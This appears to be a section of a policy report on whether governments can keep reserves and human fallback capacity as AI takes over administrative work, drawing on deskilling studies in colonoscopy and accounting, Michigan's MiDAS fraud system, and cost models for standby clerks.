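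A *legal minimum* helps only while it is higher than what politicians would choose anyway. The 90-day rule did not restrain Congress, because American imports had fallen so far that the reserve was twice the required size when the sales began. The Dutch standard is less likely to become outdated, because it sets a level of risk. But it is new, and nobody will know until 2050 whether the country has met it.

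*Rotation through ordinary use* has the clearest reason for lasting. It lowers the yearly cost of a reserve, so closing the reserve saves less. It also explains why Germany kept its grain but gave up its bunkers, though both were meant for the same threat. But it suits only goods that people buy in peacetime, which excludes smallpox vaccine. Rotation also requires replacing what is used, and the United States drained its oil reserve by selling oil without replacing it.

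*Drills* are the least closely linked to a reserve's survival. The American oil reserve held test sales and still lost its oil. Drills are worth holding because they show whether a reserve would work, but there is little sign here that they persuade anyone to pay for one.

A *felt threat* is the hardest feature to separate from the others. Finland and Sweden joined the European Union on the same day, and both had a severe financial crisis in the early 1990s. Finland's recession was deeper, yet its parliament passed the law behind its present system in the middle of it, in December 1992. Budget pressure therefore cannot explain why only Sweden sold its stocks. Finland had a fee outside the budget, but it also had a border of more than 1,300 km with Russia and many citizens who remembered fighting the Soviet Union. Either the fee or the sense of threat could have saved the stocks, and the sense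 of threat may well be why Finns accepted the fee.

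## What has happened when people had to take work back from machines?

People lose skills they do not use, whereas a grain store keeps its value as long as somebody replaces the old grain. A government that relies on automated systems would need *human fallback capacity*, meaning enough people with the skills, authority and records to take a task back. Organisations rarely take work back from machines, so there is little evidence of how well this works. Most of it comes from doctors who examined patients without an AI tool they had grown used to, and from accountants whose employer dropped their software.

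### Bowel examinations with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

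*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy late in 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

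Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be small. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the tool's prompts and paid less attention without them. That would be a case of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

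The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

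Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as would be expected if those early rates had been high by chance.

The examinations with the tool switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, no better than the 28.4% they found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that such tools raise the rate by about 8 points, so something was probably lowering it that winter. It could have been a different mix of patients or a heavier schedule, which would have lowered the rate whether the tool was on or off, or a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

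Some doctors object to the word "deskilling". In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may instead be moving their attention to parts of the job that the machine does not do. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that doctors regularly work with the tool switched off, and that hospitals score their work with and without it separately. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

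A Norwegian trial came closer to actually taking AI away from doctors. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through a total of 5,013 examinations, done before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

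| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Given the margin of error, the trial cannot rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, and the effect may wear off once the tool has gone. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, also report no sign of deskilling in their own long-running study, though they advise caution.

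In both countries the doctors still did every examination by hand, and the tool only pointed things out to them, so their results cannot show what happens to people who stop doing a task altogether.

### Accountants without their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes accountants who had handed over far more of their work. They did clients' accounting at a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over ten years, the company used a specialised program to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation. Finnish rules let a company record depreciation in its accounts in one year and on its tax return in another, so somebody has to track the difference. The program did this automatically and filled in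 the tax forms.

In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, and the accountants had to use spreadsheets. They had requested features before the change, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. The company left out a function that somebody had called a "luxury feature", which allocated the depreciation differences among the assets. The accountants noticed only about a year later, when the balance sheet did not add up.

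One of them had done the work by hand before the program arrived but had since forgotten parts of it, and another had never learned it. Both had trusted the program, which had a good record with auditors and the tax office. They rarely opened its built-in explanations, and they got little out of training on tax law changes because they knew the supplier would update the software. Their loss of skill stayed hidden until they had to work without the program.

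The accountants recovered partly by reading the tax rules, copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, and comparing their new calculations with client records that they could still open in the old program. South Korean officials had no such records after the 2025 fire destroyed their shared files. The accountants also solved problems together and wrote manuals for new staff, and the company sent them on courses. For the hardest cases, it hired the supplier of the program it had dropped. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Their manager was frustrated too, but thought that staff who understood the work would spot wrong numbers more quickly.

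The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after the change, and all the evidence comes from the memories of people who resented it. The study is therefore good evidence of how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but not of how often this happens or how severe the loss usually is. The case was also fairly easy, because the task was narrow, the law set out the rules, and the supplier was still in business and willing to sell advice. A tax or benefits office whose only expert was the failed system's supplier would be in a weaker position.

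### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency let a $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide which claimants had committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically imposed large fines on the people accused, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, says roughly 40,000 people were accused and that the system was easy to start but difficult to undo.

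| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | One administrative decision starts the automatic accusations |
| 2015 | Claimants bring a class action |
| 2017 | The agency settles a separate federal case, and the state changes the law |
| 2022 | Michigan's Supreme Court accepts that claimants can seek damages, and the state agrees to pay $20 million |
| January 2024 | A court gives the payment final approval |

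A federal settlement required Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency to make sure it had grounds for suspicion before acting, according to *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (Detroit Free Press, 2017). About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), or nearly $6,700 each on average before lawyers' fees.

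Dedyaev counts nine years of outside intervention, but most of that time went to compensation rather than to stopping the machine. The class action covered automatic findings made between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023), so the accusations seem to have ended after about 23 months.

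Part of the difficulty was that clerks have the authority to treat an unusual case leniently, but once a rule is in software, somebody has to redesign the system to soften it. The accounts also made the system look good. Officials presented the growth of the penalty fund as a public achievement, while claimants bore the cost of false accusations. Standby capacity has the opposite problem, because a budget shows its cost but not its benefit.

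Having a person check a machine's output is not always enough. In a 2022 survey cited by Dedyaev, Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the reviewers often had no meaningful control.

Dedyaev concludes that such systems routinely drift towards control and return only under strong pressure. Of the study's six cases, only MiDAS shows in full what going back required, and one researcher did all the coding for the study. Washington state, by contrast, adjusted its system for young people leaving foster care with two ordinary laws within four years.

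Michigan did not go back to manual processing. The agency kept MiDAS for other work and chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace it in November 2022 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). The new system, MiUI, started on 9 November 2026. Officials want it to automate routine claims so that staff can spend more time on complicated ones (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

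The agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week while it moved the records across (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). Claimants who missed the deadline before the closure could certify later, but their payments might be delayed. The planned closure shows that the agency preferred to stop the service briefly, an option it would not have in a breakdown lasting months, but it does not prove that staff were unable to process claims by hand.

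### The Pentagon and Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect blacklisted the company. According to reports in March, military users were reluctant to give Claude up. A court ruled against the blacklisting in August, but in September, after the six months had passed, an appeal ruling upheld the Pentagon's label.

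The phase-out replaced one AI with another instead of returning the work to staff, so it cannot show whether the same people could have managed without any AI. The users' reluctance suggests that even changing suppliers is unwelcome when people have built their work around one model.

A second supplier still protects an agency against a legal dispute, a bankruptcy or a fault in one company's model. It offers less protection if the rival models share a weakness, as the guidance computers on Ariane 5 did. Staff who can do the job by hand would be a more independent backup, but only if they have kept in practice.

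### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations are wrong to treat switching off an AI system as the end of the matter. Frimpong uses "AI debris" to mean the effects that outlast the system, including public distrust, unsettled blame, routines that staff built around the machine, and bad data. If a false finding of fraud stays in a claimant's file, the clerk who takes over the case starts from the machine's mistake.

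Frimpong also claims that removing a system does not restore the human ability it displaced. The only study of an actual withdrawal that Frimpong cites is the Finnish one, so the claim adds no independent evidence. The accountants in that study regained much of their ability, though it took months of extra work and outside help. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the ability does not come back by itself.

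Frimpong admits that there is little evidence of what happens after a tool is withdrawn. Amazon developed an experimental hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it marked down women's applications. Journalists reported the bias in detail, but nobody has published an account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong therefore calls any lasting effect on them an inference.

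The aftermath of a Dutch system is much better documented. Between 2013 and 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. These records show lasting harm to families and to trust in the state, but not whether tax officials could still assess claims well without the algorithm.

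Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations shutting down AI systems: preserve a record of the system's decisions, review what went wrong and name somebody responsible for the aftermath. Frimpong expects organisations to adopt it only under outside pressure, such as from regulators or the terms of government contracts.

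## Would governments keep people able to take over once AI outperforms them?

American government agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, according to *The government’s AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, a technology executive's opinion piece in FedScoop. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates from the agencies' own lists that this was 69% more than in 2024. Over the same year, mass firings and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Those who left included 63 tax agency employees who had been working on AI, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*.

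In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that always having a person check the AI was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, on isolated and constantly monitored networks. At the same event, an adviser at the border agency still wanted people in the loop.

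Rojas was talking about staff who check AI every day. That requires less than human fallback capacity, which is the ability to take the whole job back, but it gives people some of the practice they would need to do the work themselves. An agency that can't afford checkers is unlikely to pay for backup staff who are needed only when the AI fails.

Nobody would yet have to take over from most federal AI. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or not yet in service. Some of the AI already in service does work that staff never did. The agency that runs Medicare receives 4–5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, which is 8,000 to 10,000 claims for each investigator. If its AI models failed, the investigators could only go back to checking a small sample. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an automated tool helped cut the average time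 for processing a claim from 141 days to 81. Staff could return to the old pace if enough of them remained.

### Why the fallback looks expensive

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. Wages do not fall, so standby staff account for a growing share of what an agency spends on a task.

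A hypothetical benefits office decides a million claims a year. It used to employ 500 clerks, who each cost $100,000 a year and decided 2,000 claims. An AI system now does the work for $1 a claim, and the office keeps 50 clerks who can still do it by hand. In the first year the AI costs $1 million and the clerks cost $5 million. If the AI's price falls 13-fold a year, the AI costs under $6,000 in the third year, and the clerks account for 99.9% of the cost of deciding claims. Real bills would fall more slowly, since agencies tend to move to newer models and use them more, but anyone looking for savings would still consider cutting the clerks first.

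However, the break-even rule does not depend on the AI's price. Dismissing the clerks saves $5 million a year whether the AI costs $1 million or $6,000, and even with the clerks the office spends about a tenth of what it once did. The clerks stand out more in the budget as AI gets cheaper, but they are still just as useful.

The value of backup clerks depends on how often the AI fails and how well they can replace it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a breakdown that lasts for weeks and does $500 million of harm. Fifty clerks can decide only about 400 of the 4,000 claims that arrive each working day, but if they choose the most urgent ones, they might prevent 60% of the harm. That would save $6 million a year on average, slightly more than the clerks cost. If they were out of practice and could prevent only 20% of the harm, they would save $2 million, and the office would be right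 to let them go. It would also be right to let them go if they stayed in practice but a better AI halved the chance of a breakdown.

The clerks' workload could also be very uneven. An AI that gets 1% of claims wrong makes 10,000 mistakes a year, which five clerks could correct if the mistakes came evenly, but they may not. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI coding agents and found that recent errors helped to predict further ones. Their evidence is thin, with only 52 incidents in the coding sessions they used as a test. They also model when a supervisor should take over from an AI agent, but they assume the human is costly and reliable, which leaves out the loss of skill.

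### How much practice keeps a skill alive

A simple rule for this comes from Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, who model a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Let *h* be the share of the work that still involves people. Workers lose skill at a rate *g* on the share they leave to the AI, 1 − *h*. On the share they are involved in, they learn at a rate *f*, but only when the AI fails, which happens with probability *p*. Their skill holds steady when the loss equals the gain:

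g × (1 − h) = f × p × h, which gives h = g / (f × p + g)

If *g* is 0.1 and *f* is 1, people must take part in 67% of the work when the AI fails 5% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A better AI therefore requires more human work to preserve the same skill, because people have fewer failures to learn from. Singh and colleagues also show that a firm with no competitors for its workers would instead involve its staff less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need the fallback less.

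Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the rule to five occupations and gets 75% for software development and auditing and 92% for radiology. These figures are rough because the published studies Bauer relied on vary in quality. Bauer assumes that radiologists lose skill quickly because of the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, and bases the failure rate for software mainly on studies from 2022 and 2023, when AI wrote worse code than it does now.

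A rule that keeps people busy on nine-tenths of the work would cancel most of the benefit of having the AI. But it rests on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. Bauer also works out what happens if a case that the AI gets right teaches a fraction *k* as much as a failure does. The share becomes g / (f × (k + p × (1 − k)) + g), and with the same *g* and *f* it looks like this:

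| AI's failure rate | Correct cases teach nothing | They teach a tenth as much as failures | They teach half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% |

The value of *k* matters far more than the AI's failure rate. Bauer thinks *k* is close to zero, and cites a study in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. But the study tested people who saw the AI's answer first. A clerk who decides a claim unaided and is then told the right answer should learn from it whether or not the AI would have failed.

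Rules for reactor operators suggest that much less practice can be enough. An American operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take a yearly operating test. The regulator chose these hours by judgement, and operators also train on simulators, so the 11% figure can't be taken as the minimum for other jobs.

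Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a gloomier result with a different model. They find that human skill falls gradually until AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, and then collapses. At 95%, people retain less than a twentieth of full skill. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of their skill. The collapse follows largely from the assumption that people need some of a skill to relearn it, so those who have lost nearly all of it recover very slowly even if the AI disappears. Park and colleagues test the model on school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries, which is weak evidence about professionals who work with AI. By their measure, GPT-4 had already passed the 85% threshold when it was released in March 2023, so either a collapse has been under way for more than three years or exam-style benchmarks are a poor guide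 to when one begins.

### What a careful organisation would choose

Even a careful manager might let the human fallback decay, and Gan and Gan (2026) show why in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They simulate an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. The organisation bears all the harm from errors it misses, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses the amount of practice and training with the lowest total cost. The table compares three such organisations, with checkers of different quality, after a long spell without a breakdown.

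| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6% of the errors, and staff with the best checker do not catch many more than that when it fails. Yet their organisation made no mistake, because over a long run of good and bad periods it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. An auditor who looked at the average would praise the organisation with the best checker, even though it misses 41% of errors during breakdowns and the other misses 23%.

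Government agencies probably have weaker incentives than that to keep people able to take over. When Gan and Gan assume that an organisation pays for only 30% of the harm, the organisation with the medium checker catches 23% of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 50%. In the Michigan unemployment case, claimants bore most of the cost of false accusations for years before the state paid any of it.

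The quick recovery in the last column depends on training that starts at once and works quickly. Gan and Gan warn that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". If staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37). Swedish planners similarly assumed that they could rebuild the food stocks within a year.

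Recruitment gives employers another reason to keep skilled work for people. In the model by Singh and colleagues, employers who cannot compete on pay can attract good workers by offering jobs that build skill. This could apply to civil services, which have fixed pay scales. A tax office that left every hard case to AI might attract no capable staff. But this motive applies mainly to workers who are already highly skilled, and they take their skill with them when they change jobs, which makes employers invest less in some versions of the model.

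Other 2026 studies assume more of the answer. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) derive a condition under which replacing a worker is the cheapest choice, after allowing for the risk of failure. They assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with ability than the cost of human skill does. They also leave out law and politics, the main things that could stop a government from acting on the result.

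In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the AI research group at the Spanish bank Santander, propose a procedure that scores each role for risks that ordinary cost comparisons omit. One is the loss of a backup that wouldn't fail at the same time as the AI. In their example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for that risk, below the 0.70 needed to protect the job. A human supervisor stays only because the role scores 0.85 for exposure to regulation. The researchers also assume that the backup risk shrinks each year as AI improves, while the regulatory risk grows. The weights are the group's own judgement, but the example suggests that in practice regulation would protect human roles more than the need for backup would.

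### Could another AI be the backup?

Standby staff are only one way to keep a service running. An agency could also pay a second AI supplier, or keep an older model on its own computers. A stored model does not lose its skills when unused and costs little to keep, so it is more like a grain reserve than a team of clerks is. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposal for bringing AI under the rules firms already use for other kinds of breakdown, recommends building systems so that an organisation can switch AI providers.

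In the imaginary benefits office, a backup AI could make the 50 clerks hard to justify. If the main system has a 2% yearly chance of a long breakdown, and one breakdown in ten also disables the backup, the yearly chance of losing both is 0.2%. The clerks would then save an average of $600,000 a year but cost $5 million. They would be worth their cost only if more than four in five breakdowns also disabled the backup AI, or if losing both systems would do more than about $4 billion of harm.

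The case for keeping people therefore depends on the risk of common-cause failure, where one problem stops both AI systems. Two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Their models may have been trained on much of the same text and so make the same mistake on an unusual claim. Attackers may find one trick that works on both, or a court may forbid automated decisions. Both systems also rely on the agency's records, so a fire like the one in South Korea's data centre would stop them together. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues state that AI systems tend to fail together when conditions are new, hostile or ambiguous, and that people do not fail with them.

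An agency can measure part of this risk by running both models on the same old claims. If each gets 2% wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 claims in 10,000. If both are wrong on 100, the backup fails on half of the claims the main system gets wrong. The test would not reveal a shared cloud company or a legal risk. Somebody would have to check the contracts for those.

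Human backup is not necessarily independent of the AI either. The radiologists who followed the AI's wrong suggestions made the same mistakes it did, and clerks need records as much as computers do.

| Backup | The supplier fails or withdraws | A flaw affects most AI models | The records are lost | What it needs in quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | Works | May fail too | Fails | A contract and regular tests |
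| Older model on the agency's computers | Works | May fail too | Fails | Updates when the rules change |
| Staff who practise without AI | Works | Works | Works only with copies | Real cases and teachers |
| Pausing the service | Claimants wait | Claimants wait | Claimants wait | A list of claims that cannot wait |

Pausing is a better option with AI than it was with clerks, because an AI that returns after two weeks can clear the backlog quickly. The office therefore needs people mainly for claims that cannot wait that long. Gan and Gan also suggest accepting more false alarms during a breakdown. In their simulation, when the best checker is unavailable, staff catch 50.6% of errors if they are allowed to wrongly stop 20% of sound cases, compared with 21.5% if they are allowed to wrongly stop 5%.

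AI might also help keep people trained by making up practice cases and marking the answers, though its effect on their skills can depend on how they use it. In an experiment that Park and colleagues describe, students who could get direct answers from GPT-4 scored 17% lower in later exams without it, while those whose AI tutor gave only hints showed no decline. An agency would have to do this training before a breakdown, since it might have no AI to use during one.

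Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes a safeguard that human officials provide and a second AI could not. A leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents must now persuade many officials, some of whom will refuse or tell the press, whereas a leader who inherits an AI review process can keep revising a case until the system approves it. Peterson's argument comes from a formal model and a stylised example, and he notes that standard procedures of any kind carry some of this risk. The argument also implies that the government with the most to gain from removing the officials is the least likely to fund them.

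### Contingency plans in law

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to have contingency plans or backup systems in case their higher-impact automated systems become unavailable. A department could meet that duty with another computer system, without keeping anyone who can do the work. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring human backup, because organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage without it. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stop a system, but that is much easier than doing its work afterwards.

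A written backup plan may be of little use. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate, and argues that firms should treat finding one as a serious failure. Sweden's files on its war-important companies were fictional in this sense long before parliament abolished them. American agencies already struggle with simpler duties. They must provide information on testing, monitoring and appeals procedures for every high-impact use of AI, but Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in service in 2025.

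Aviation shows the weakness of giving advice without checking whether people follow it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because reliance on the autopilot was weakening their skills. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so. The reactor rules have lasted better because they require operators to log hours and take tests. They also arose in an industry where accidents are easy to imagine, whereas it is harder to picture a disaster caused by benefits clerks who have forgotten how to assess claims.

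### Slow change and sudden cuts

Institutions may change too slowly for the loss of human backup to matter soon. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. Michigan took four years to replace its unemployment system after choosing a contractor. If other agencies move at that speed, for many years they will still employ people who know the manual work, and they will have time to decide which skills to keep.

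The American cuts of 2025 weaken that reassurance, since the government lost a quarter of a million workers while most of its AI was still on trial. Human backup can also shrink gradually without anyone deciding to cut it. If 6% of the clerks who know the manual work retire or leave each year, and the office hires no replacements because the AI is handling the work, 54% of them remain after ten years and 29% after twenty.

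Contractors may hold much of the remaining knowledge. Brookings found that outside companies had helped build 72% of the AI systems in full use, counting only those for which agencies reported how they were built. The Finnish accountants who lost their software could hire its supplier for advice, but an agency could not count on that if its supplier had failed or fallen out with it.

### Which funding rules would suit skills?

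The arrangements that kept grain, oil and dikes funded for decades offer some models, but each needs changes before it could protect a skill.

A fee outside the ordinary budget would help only if its income kept up with the cost of the clerks. If the benefits office had to put a fixed percentage of its AI spending into a training fund, and the AI's price fell 13-fold in a year, the fund's income would fall 13-fold too. Finland's energy fee lost half its value in about two decades, while this fund's income could fall by more than nine-tenths in a year. A fee of $5 on every claim would raise the clerks' $5 million however cheap the AI became, as long as the fee rose with wages.

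*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) calls for stronger protection, with constitutionally shielded budgets that only a supermajority can change. Sahoo argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, and that the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with milder safeguards. These figures come from a simulation that uses no real data, so they illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The argument fits what happened to stockpiles, which also lost out to more visible needs.

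A protected budget can still pay for staff who have lost their skills, so a legal minimum would have to specify what staff must be able to do. The Dutch flood standard sets a level of safety instead of a budget, and an equivalent for the benefits office might require staff to decide the most urgent tenth of claims correctly for a month without AI. Gan and Gan describe how to test this by planting known errors among sound cases, then counting the errors people miss and the sound cases they wrongly reject. About 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases would reveal a large shortfall, but not a small yearly decline. In their simulation, requiring organisations to catch at least half of all errors during a breakdown adds about 15% to costs for the one with the best checker and nothing for the other two.

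Ordinary use did the most to preserve the Swiss and Finnish stocks. The closest equivalent for government AI is to have clerks decide a share of real claims by hand. The 50 clerks could handle 100,000 claims a year. Those claims would also provide the control group that Landau wanted, because a steady difference between the clerks' decisions and the AI's would show that one of them was making mistakes. This comparison would be useful every month, even if the AI never broke down.

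Once the AI is better than people, however, letting clerks practise on real claims would harm the public. If clerks get 5% of claims wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong, the clerks would make 4,000 more mistakes a year on the 100,000 claims, and newspapers would find the families affected. The office could avoid most of those mistakes by having the clerk decide first and then comparing the answer with the AI's. Singh and colleagues report that some institutions already make staff commit to a judgement before they consult AI. Clerks would still get practice and would learn from the comparison what they got wrong. But the office would be paying $5 million a year largely for decisions it intended to correct, which is much harder to defend than buying rice that people will eat.

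The clerks also become less useful in ordinary times as the AI improves, whereas grain feeds people just as well as before. Agencies may write more complicated rules once software can apply them, and may take on more work than any staff could handle, as Medicare already does with its fraud checks. The job would then be too complicated or too large for the clerks to take over.

Goods and money are also easier to replace than skilled staff. After Sweden sold its grain, it could buy more because farmers elsewhere still grew it, and American banks could refill their insurance fund after the crisis. If every benefits office stops deciding claims by hand, no office will have experienced staff for another to hire, and each year fewer retired clerks will be left to teach the work. After a disaster, a government could restore funding for a human fallback and still wait years for trained staff.
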